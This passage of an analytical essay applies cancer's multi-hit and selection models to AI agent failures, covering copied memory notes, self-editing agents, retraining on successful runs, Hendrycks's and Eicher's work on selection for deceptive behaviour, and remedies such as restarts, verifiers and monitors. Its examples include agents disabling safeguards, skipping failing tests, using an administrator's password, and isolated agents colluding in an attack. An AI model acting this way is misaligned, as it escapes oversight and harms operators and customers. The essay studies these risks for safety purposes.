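Without selection, the first hit does not speed up the second. In the earlier example, each of three deviations occurs once in 10,000 hours on average. A run that already has one of them waits another 5,000 hours on average for either of the other two, because there is no growing clone to shorten the wait. Failures that need many hits should therefore be much rarer in AI systems than in tissues. The 10,000 runs of 1,000 hours produced 8.6 failures when three hits were needed, and would produce about 0.08 if five were needed. A multi-hit account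 of AI failures is therefore most plausible for two or three hits, unless deviations are very frequent or make one another more likely.

Recurring patterns would also have a different cause in AI systems. Drivers are more common in tumours than chance would predict because the cells that carry them multiplied, whereas decisive deviations would be more common than chance in failed AI runs because investigators look only at runs that failed. The second effect doesn't depend on reproduction, so comparing failed runs with successful ones still makes sense.

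The multi-hit model's arithmetic also holds without selection. Armitage and Doll's formula assumes a fixed number of cell lines, constant rates and no clonal growth, and it arguably describes a fleet of separate AI runs better than it describes a tissue. The effects of clean restarts and of flaws present from the start don't depend on selection either.

AI agents may also have a substitute for selection that cells lack. A mutation occurs whether or not it would help the cell, and selection sorts the results afterwards. An agent's deviations, however, are often responses to an obstacle. The billing system wrote its note because a failing test blocked its work, and it used the administrator's password because it lacked a permission. Safeguards are frequently the obstacle, so an agent trying to finish its work may disable them far more often than random errors would. A tumour needs many generations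 of cells to develop that kind of bias, but an agent could show it within an hour, without reproducing and without any wish to cause harm.

### Notes that spread from run to run

Some AI systems come closer to meeting the conditions because they copy part of their state. Suppose the company starts 1,000 of its 10,000 runs from the memory file of an earlier run, and the file contains one of the three hits. The expected number of failures rises from 8.6 to about 17. If the file contains two of the hits, it rises to about 103. Copying the file increases the number of runs that need only the remaining hits to fail, much as clonal growth increases the number of cells that already carry a mutation. This is true even if the file was copied for reasons unrelated to the hits it contains.

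An engineer might well copy the file because it also contains a useful note about the payment software. The useful note is then the driver in the evolutionary sense, because it is the reason the file gets copied, and the dangerous note is a passenger that spreads along with it. Yet the dangerous note is decisive in the eventual failure, while the useful one is harmless. Biologists can usually treat the growth of a tumour and the disease it causes as one process, but a copied note's role in spreading can be the opposite of its role in the failure.

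Selection begins when a note's content affects how often it gets copied, as it would if agents kept the notes that helped them finish sooner. Suppose a note contains an instruction to skip a slow test, and agents copy it 5% more often than the alternative in each round. It would go from 1% of runs to half of them in about 94 rounds, or about three months at one round a day. With the 0.4% advantage of a typical cancer driver mutation, it would take more than three years.

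Here the notes reproduce, not the agents. The *NOTCH1* findings are a useful warning for anyone auditing them. An auditor who looked for the most widely copied notes would find the ones that are best at being copied. Most of those might be harmless, and a note that spread less could be much more dangerous.

Agents can also pass behaviour to one another without reproducing. In July 2026, for example, OpenAI agents that were supposed to be isolated communicated during an evaluation and, according to METR, hundreds of them joined an attack on another company's platform. This resembles an infection more than a growing clone, but it can still bring several hits together in one run if different agents contribute different hits.

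### Agents that modify themselves

An agent that rewrites its own instructions has variation and inheritance, since each version is a changed copy of the last. But if only one version exists at a time, no version can out-reproduce another. Changes may still accumulate, as mutations can in a cell that never divides.

An AI agent is subject to selection if it produces several versions of itself, tests them and keeps the best. Suppose that one edit in a hundred removes a slow safety check, and that the test measures only speed, so this edit always wins. An agent that makes one edit a night and keeps it regardless of the result would lose the check after 100 nights on average. An agent that tries ten edits a night and keeps the fastest would lose it after about ten. The selection works as designed in this example, and the fault is in the test, which gives no credit for the safety check.

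### Retraining on a system's own work

Developers can also make a temporary deviation permanent by training the next version of a model on records of the current version's behaviour. A deviation that existed only in some runs' memory files then becomes part of the weights, and every later run starts with it. In the terms used for retinoblastoma, this is like a somatic mutation becoming an inherited one.

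Developers add selection when they train only on successful runs. Suppose that the billing system skips the failing test in 10% of its runs. Of these runs, 90% finish the job, compared with 60% of the runs that try to fix the test. The company keeps the finished runs and trains the next version on them. About 14% of the kept runs skipped the test. If each new version skips the test as often as the runs it was trained on, the share rises to 20% after a second round and 27% after a third, and by the sixth round most of the kept runs skip the test. This can happen without anyone intending or noticing it if the company counts runs as successful without checking how they succeeded.

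*Simulating the Evolution of Alignment and Values in Machine Intelligence* (Eicher, 2026) studies selection in a population of simulated models. Each model holds a set of "beliefs", and each belief has one number for how well it does on a test and another for how much good it does in use. Models with higher test scores contribute more to the next generation. A belief is deceptive if it raises the test score but does harm in use.

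The outcome depends mainly on ρ, the correlation between a belief's test score and its real value. Before any selection, the expected share of deceptive beliefs is 1/4 − arcsin(ρ)/2π, which is 25% if the correlation is zero, about 10% if it is 0.8, and zero if it is perfect. When the correlation was zero, selection raised the share from 25% to about 35%, probably because it removes low-scoring beliefs whether they do harm or good, and half of the beliefs that remain are harmful. The final share changed little with how strongly test scores affected reproduction.

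In another version of the simulation, beliefs came from good, neutral and deceptive groups. When 10% of the starting beliefs came from the deceptive group, about 32% were deceptive at the end. That probably overstates the rise, because the final count seems to include slightly harmful beliefs from the neutral group. The simulation uses lists of numbers rather than language models, and assumes that real harm never reduces a model's chance of being copied. It shows what would happen if models were selected using imperfect tests, but not how closely real developers follow that process.

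### Operators who keep whatever seems to work

Even when AI systems have fixed weights and separate memories, people can select among their instructions. A company might run three sets of instructions for its billing system in different regions and, after a few months, adopt the fastest set everywhere. This meets all three conditions for selection: the instructions vary, the company's staff copy them faithfully, and some sets get copied more than others.

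This kind of selection works well against common failures but badly against rare ones. If a set of instructions causes a serious failure in one run out of 1,000, a trial of 50 runs has a 95% chance of showing none. The staff would see only that the new instructions were faster. Instructions that gain speed by leaving out safeguards can therefore spread through a company until the hits they make possible coincide.

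*Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (Hendrycks, 2023) extends this kind of argument to the whole AI industry. Companies and armies compete, so they adopt the most effective AI agents and copy their rivals' successful designs. They also remove human checks that slow work down, especially after months without needing to correct anything. Agents with weaker constraints tend to do better because they have more options. Hendrycks's example is an agent told "don't get caught breaking the law", which can do everything a law-abiding agent can and more. Since evolution tends to favour selfish behaviour, Hendrycks concludes that the most influential AI systems will probably have little motivation to cooperate with people. Careful developers could not prevent this by building safe systems, because less careful developers' systems would outcompete them.

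One objection is that this is closer to breeding than to natural selection. People decide which AI models to build, sell and switch off, and dog breeders have produced many animals gentler than wolves. Customers also have reason to drop an agent that damages their business. Hendrycks answers that competition leaves companies with less choice than they appear to have. That seems right where the harm falls on others or stays hidden. It is less convincing where the buyer would quickly suffer from the harm, as with many failures of a billing system.

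The speed of selection in AI systems is also uncertain. Selection acts over generations, and Hendrycks expects that AI systems will eventually go through a generation in minutes by modifying their own code. At present, developers replace their models every few months and design each one deliberately. With a new model every four months, the six rounds of retraining in the billing example would take two years, and somebody might investigate why the test never runs during that time. Developers can also go back to an earlier version of a model, an option that has no equivalent for a patient with a tumour.

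Hendrycks's argument, moreover, concerns changes from one generation of AI systems to the next. It gives no reason for a single run to be more dangerous in its fourth week than in its first. If the argument is right, selection would affect what each run starts with. In the earlier example, one hit built into every run raised the expected number of failures from 8.6 to 91, and selection among models or instructions is one way such a hit could be built in.

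## Which remedies each view recommends and how they have performed

The three views predict different results from the same change, so remedies can serve as tests of them. If a failure needs several hits, preventing any one of them prevents the failure, and halving the length of a run more than halves its chance of failure. If one fault is enough, a company can only make faults rarer or check each consequential action before it happens. If small deviations add up to a failure, someone has to track the total and periodically reduce it.

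The table applies this to the invented company with 10,000 runs of 1,000 hours. The drift column uses the earlier example in which a run fails after 100 small deviations.

| Change | One fault | Three hits | Drift |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 8.6 failures | 8.6 failures | about half of all runs fail |
| Halve the rate of every deviation | 4.3 | 1.2 | almost none |
| Split each run in two, with a clean start | 8.6 | 2.3 | almost none |
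| Prevent one particular kind of deviation | about 8.6, if there are thousands of kinds | 0, if it is one of the three | slightly fewer |

Most of the remedies that researchers have studied don't separate the views this cleanly, because they wipe out all of a run's deviations together.

### Removing polyps

Doctors already interrupt a multi-hit process when they remove polyps from the bowel. The review *Toward Precision Colorectal Cancer Screening* traces the rationale to Fearon and Vogelstein's sequence, in which most colorectal cancers grow out of visible lesions that doctors can find and remove before the last steps occur. Removing an adenoma takes out the whole clone, with every hit it has gathered, without repairing any genes, so the nearest AI counterpart is to shut down a run that already has some of the hits.

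*Long-term effects of colonoscopy screening on colorectal cancer incidence and mortality* (Kaminski, Kalager and Loberg, 2026) reports on NordICC, a trial of 84,583 people aged 55 to 64 in Norway, Poland and Sweden. A third of them, chosen at random, were invited to have a single colonoscopy, an examination of the whole colon with a camera. After 13 years, according to HCPLive's *NordICC* (2026), 1.46% of the invited group had developed colorectal cancer, compared with 1.80% of the others, a reduction of 19%. Only about 42% of those invited had the examination. The estimated reduction for them was 45%, although people who accept an invitation may differ from people who don't.

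If these cancers arose from normal tissue in a single step, removing polyps would not have prevented any. But 45% is much less than a full reset would achieve. With three hits, Armitage and Doll's formula predicts that returning a 60-year-old's colon to its state at birth would prevent about 99% of colon cancers over the next 13 years. A colonoscopy misses some polyps, leaves behind cells that have a first hit but have not formed a visible growth, and comes too late for cancers that already exist.

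The effect on deaths is less certain. EMJ's *Colonoscopy* reports that 0.41% of the invited group and 0.47% of the other group died of colorectal cancer, a difference that chance could explain. The planners had expected 0.82%, so the trial had far fewer deaths to compare than intended. *Effects of Screening Colonoscopy on Colorectal Cancer Mortality* argues that the ten-year results came too early to show the true effect on deaths.

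A Norwegian trial with a longer follow-up offered some people sigmoidoscopy, which examines only the lower part of the colon. The analysis compared 20,552 people who were offered screening with 78,102 who were not (HealthDay, 2026). After 23 years, according to a summary by the Institut national du cancer (2026), 1.4% of the men offered screening had died of colorectal cancer, compared with 2.2% of the other men. For women the figures were 1.3% and 1.4%. The effect was strongest for cancers in and just above the rectum, which the instrument reaches, so removing polyps probably did prevent cancers there. The multi-hit view doesn't explain why women benefited so little.

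### Large animals and extra copies of TP53

An elephant has roughly a hundred times as many cells as a person. In Armitage and Doll's model, with the same mutation rates and number of hits, it should get about a hundred times as much cancer. But in a lecture reported in Harvard Gazette's *Before cancer kills, it cheats*, the evolutionary biologist Athena Aktipis said that larger organisms are not more prone to cancer. This is called Peto's paradox, after the epidemiologist Richard Peto.

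On the multi-hit view, a large animal needs only modest changes to offset the cancer risk from its extra cells. If a cancer requires three hits, lowering the rate of each to about a fifth offsets a hundredfold increase in cells, because the three reductions multiply. If one hit were enough, its rate would have to fall to a hundredth. The same applies to a company that grows from 10,000 runs to a million. Its expected failures rise from 8.6 to about 860 if nothing else changes. Cutting the rate of each of the three deviations to a fifth brings failures back to roughly their original level, and so does adding two more independent safeguards that are down as often as the existing ones.

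Elephants may have extra safeguards against cancer. Aktipis pointed out that they have about twenty times as many copies of *TP53* as humans, so a cell might have to lose many copies before it escapes the gene's control.

There are good reasons to doubt that this explains the paradox. Most of the extra copies are shortened versions of the gene, and it is unclear how much they do. Whales are even larger and seem to manage without extra copies. Twenty copies would also give far more protection than a hundredfold increase in cells requires, if each were a full, independent backup. Biologists also disagree about how complete the paradox is, since some comparisons find slightly more cancer in larger species.

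### Restarting the runs that stray furthest

Lee proposes a remedy that fits the drift view. A monitor would check every run three-quarters of the way through and restart the third that had kept least closely to the usual tools for their task. Lee estimates that this would raise the success rate of the restarted runs by 8.8 percentage points, from 44.9% to 53.7%. Restarting only the runs that fell more than 10% below the average for the same model and task would affect 11.7% of runs and raise their success rate by 13.1 points.

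These are calculations that nobody has yet checked by restarting runs. They assume that a restarted run would keep to the usual tools as closely as successful runs do. This assumption looks generous, although Lee calls it conservative. A restarted run is another attempt by the same model, which succeeded in about 49% of its attempts in the data behind the estimate. A plain restart might therefore gain four or five points instead of 8.8.

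The data also cover only the 22.5% of model-task pairs with mixed results. In another 65% of pairs, the model failed all three attempts, so a fourth would seldom help. If a company restarted the bottom third of runs on every task, Lee's figure would imply an overall gain of less than one percentage point.

Even a confirmed gain would not show that the runs had drifted, since a restart removes a single wrong turn just as well.

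### Restarting from a checked result

Zhao tested a restart on the arithmetic task in which each step uses the previous result. When the task had 48 steps, few of Qwen3-8B's runs were still correct near the end. Zhao then gave the model steps 25 to 48 as a new 24-step problem, starting from the correct result of step 24. In each block of six steps, 1.4% to 4.6% of the runs that were still correct went wrong, about the same as in an ordinary 24-step problem. At those rates, 83% to 95% of runs would complete the second half without an error.

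The later steps were therefore not inherently harder, and a fresh start did lower the risk. Restarting would not help if the hazard were constant, but the multi-hit and drift views both predict that it would. However, a single wrong step fails this task, so the restart lowered the rate of one kind of fault and did not clear accumulated hits. Zhao also could not tell whether the model did better because its lists were shorter or because its earlier working was gone.

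The method requires someone to know the correct intermediate result. Here a program could calculate it, but the billing company would have to check its accounts independently before each handover, which might cost more than the work itself. If the check missed an error, the new run would start from a wrong figure without the records that might have exposed it.

### A shorter context

An easier way to clear old mistakes is to show the model less of its history. Sinha and colleagues tested this with Gemma3 12B on their running-total task. The fewer recent turns they kept in its context, the longer the model kept the total correct.

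Mittal found the opposite. In three tasks, agents kept several account balances, followed one variable through a series of changes, or made successive edits to a short text. Some agents saw their full history, while others saw only the recent part and a carried-over state. Each time the number of steps doubled, the odds of success (the chance of success divided by the chance of failure) fell by about 36% with the full history and about 50% with the shortened one. At those rates, an agent that completed 90% of two-step tasks would complete 61% of 32-step tasks with the full history and 36% with the shortened one.

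The results probably differ because the two tasks depend on old text to different degrees. In the running total, the latest answer contains everything the model needs from the past, so older turns add little except mistakes to imitate. An account balance may have last changed twenty turns ago, and an agent that can no longer see that turn depends on the carried-over state being right. Mittal's explanation is that the agent loses the earlier reasoning it was building on. The two studies also used different models, which may account for some of the gap.

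The billing system is closer to Mittal's tasks. It lost the rule about large refunds when it summarized its context, so shortening the context this way can remove some hits but add another.

Sinha and colleagues also tried to correct mistakes without deleting anything, by telling models to check the previous total at every turn. Gemma3 models did better at first, but the checking filled their context sooner, and their accuracy then fell more sharply. Qwen3 reasoning models hardly improved and sometimes made new arithmetic errors while checking. Taking a majority vote among several answers from the same model helped only slightly. Voting works well when mistakes are independent across answers, so the small gain suggests that the same mistakes often appeared in several answers.

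### Choosing among attempts and checking actions

Running a task several times and keeping the best attempt has produced the largest measured gain on realistic tasks. Rahman and colleagues used Scout, the small model they trained on their readers' labels, to estimate how likely each attempt was to be correct.

| Benchmark | Attempts per task | Success with one attempt | Success with Scout's choice |
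|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 (text commands) | 5 | 81.8% | 90.2% |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing software) | 3 | 75.6% | 78.0% |
| BixBench (biological data) | 16 | 50.1% | 53.2% |

Terminal-Bench has only 89 tasks, so the gain there is seven or eight tasks. The gain also depends on which model is the judge. Choosing from the same attempts, Gemini 3.1 Pro reached 84.3% and Gemini 3 Flash reached 80.9%, the latter slightly below the score for a single attempt. Scout may have done best on this benchmark partly because most of its training runs came from similar tasks.

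Choosing among several attempts, like restarting, works whether the rejected attempts failed from one fault or many. It also requires attempts that the company can discard. The billing system could not send the same refunds five times, so it would have to prepare the payments five times and have a verifier choose one version before sending any. This amounts to checking a consequential action in advance.

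The one-fault view recommends that kind of check, but simple versions seem likely to miss many unsafe actions. The agent acknowledged no risk in 97% of the 65 unsafe actions that Rahman and colleagues found, so a system that waits for the agent to ask permission would seldom have stopped them. A search for suspicious keywords missed 77%. Removing the permission is more dependable, as long as nobody restores it for an urgent job. Elevated access can also bypass a required approval, as it did in the Kiro outage.

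### What a restart leaves in place

On benchmarks, each new attempt usually starts with a fresh copy of the whole environment. In a deployment, files, memory and permissions persist through a restart, so restarting the billing system would clear only one of its three deviations.

| Deviation or damage | Where it is | After a restart | What would remove it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Note to skip the failing test | memory file | still there, and the system reads it again | restoring an older copy of the file |
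| Access to the administrator's password | another computer system | still valid | changing the password |
| Missing rule about large refunds | summary in the context | gone, if the original instructions load again | the restart itself |
| Refunds already sent | customers' accounts | unchanged | asking for the money back |

The rule would also stay missing after a restart if the system had saved its summary to memory. A restart can even make a lasting deviation harder to find, because the old context might have included the reason for skipping the test, while the new one contains only the instruction to skip it.

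To get the full benefit of shorter runs, a company has to restore files and memory from a version it trusts and withdraw permissions that the next run doesn't need. Restoring old memory also discards anything useful the system has learned since. Nobody appears to have measured how much of the benefit remains when a company resets only the context.

### The cost of chasing harmless deviations

Cancer screening has a similar problem called overdiagnosis, in which doctors find and treat an abnormality that would never have harmed the patient. In South Korea, thyroid cancer diagnoses rose many times over after ultrasound screening became common, while deaths barely changed. Polyps are a milder example. Most never become cancer, but doctors can't tell which ones will, so they remove them all. The NordICC figures imply roughly 120 colonoscopies for each cancer prevented.

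The ratio could be far worse for AI systems. In the invented company, harmless deviations occur once every ten hours, or about a million times in 10,000 runs. Correcting every deviation to prevent 8.6 failures would take more than 100,000 corrections for each one prevented. If one correction in 1,000 introduced one of the three decisive deviations, the reviewers would create about 1,000 of those, roughly a third as many as arise without any review.

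Automatic reviewers also raise many false alarms. Rahman and colleagues asked GPT-5.5 to identify the failures in a set of software runs, roughly half of which had failed. It caught 82% of the failures, but about two in five of the runs it flagged had not failed. At the same error rates, if only 8.6 in 10,000 runs failed, it would catch about seven failures and raise about 5,500 false alarms. Claude Opus 4.6 flagged fewer runs but missed about two-thirds of the failures. Newer models may do better, but even a reviewer that wrongly flagged 1% of good runs would raise about 100 false alarms in 10,000 runs.

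Treating everything can also backfire when it selects for problems that resist treatment. Aktipis described a cancer treatment in which doctors give drugs only while a tumour is growing, because continuous treatment lets drug-resistant cells take over. Similarly, if agents copy notes from run to run, a filter that deletes every suspicious note it finds could leave the ones it can't recognise to spread.

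More frequent checks don't necessarily prevent more harm. *Starting Surveillance Colonoscopy After High-Risk Adenoma Removal* (Barbor, 2026) describes EPoS II, a trial testing whether people who have had high-risk polyps removed can safely wait five years for their next colonoscopy instead of three. *A Decade-Long Trial Asks When the Next Colonoscopy Should Come* (Fitness, Health and Nutrition, 2026) reports that among 10,799 adults, the three-year and five-year groups had the same rate of cancer over five and a half years. The result is interim, and the five-year group had only just reached their colonoscopy, so a difference could still appear by the trial's planned end at ten years.

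Under the multi-hit view, early checks should help little, because few hits have accumulated soon after a clean start. If a failure needs three hits, a full reset one-tenth of the way through a run prevents about a quarter of the failures, while one at the halfway point prevents about three-quarters. If a single hit is enough, a reset at either point prevents none.
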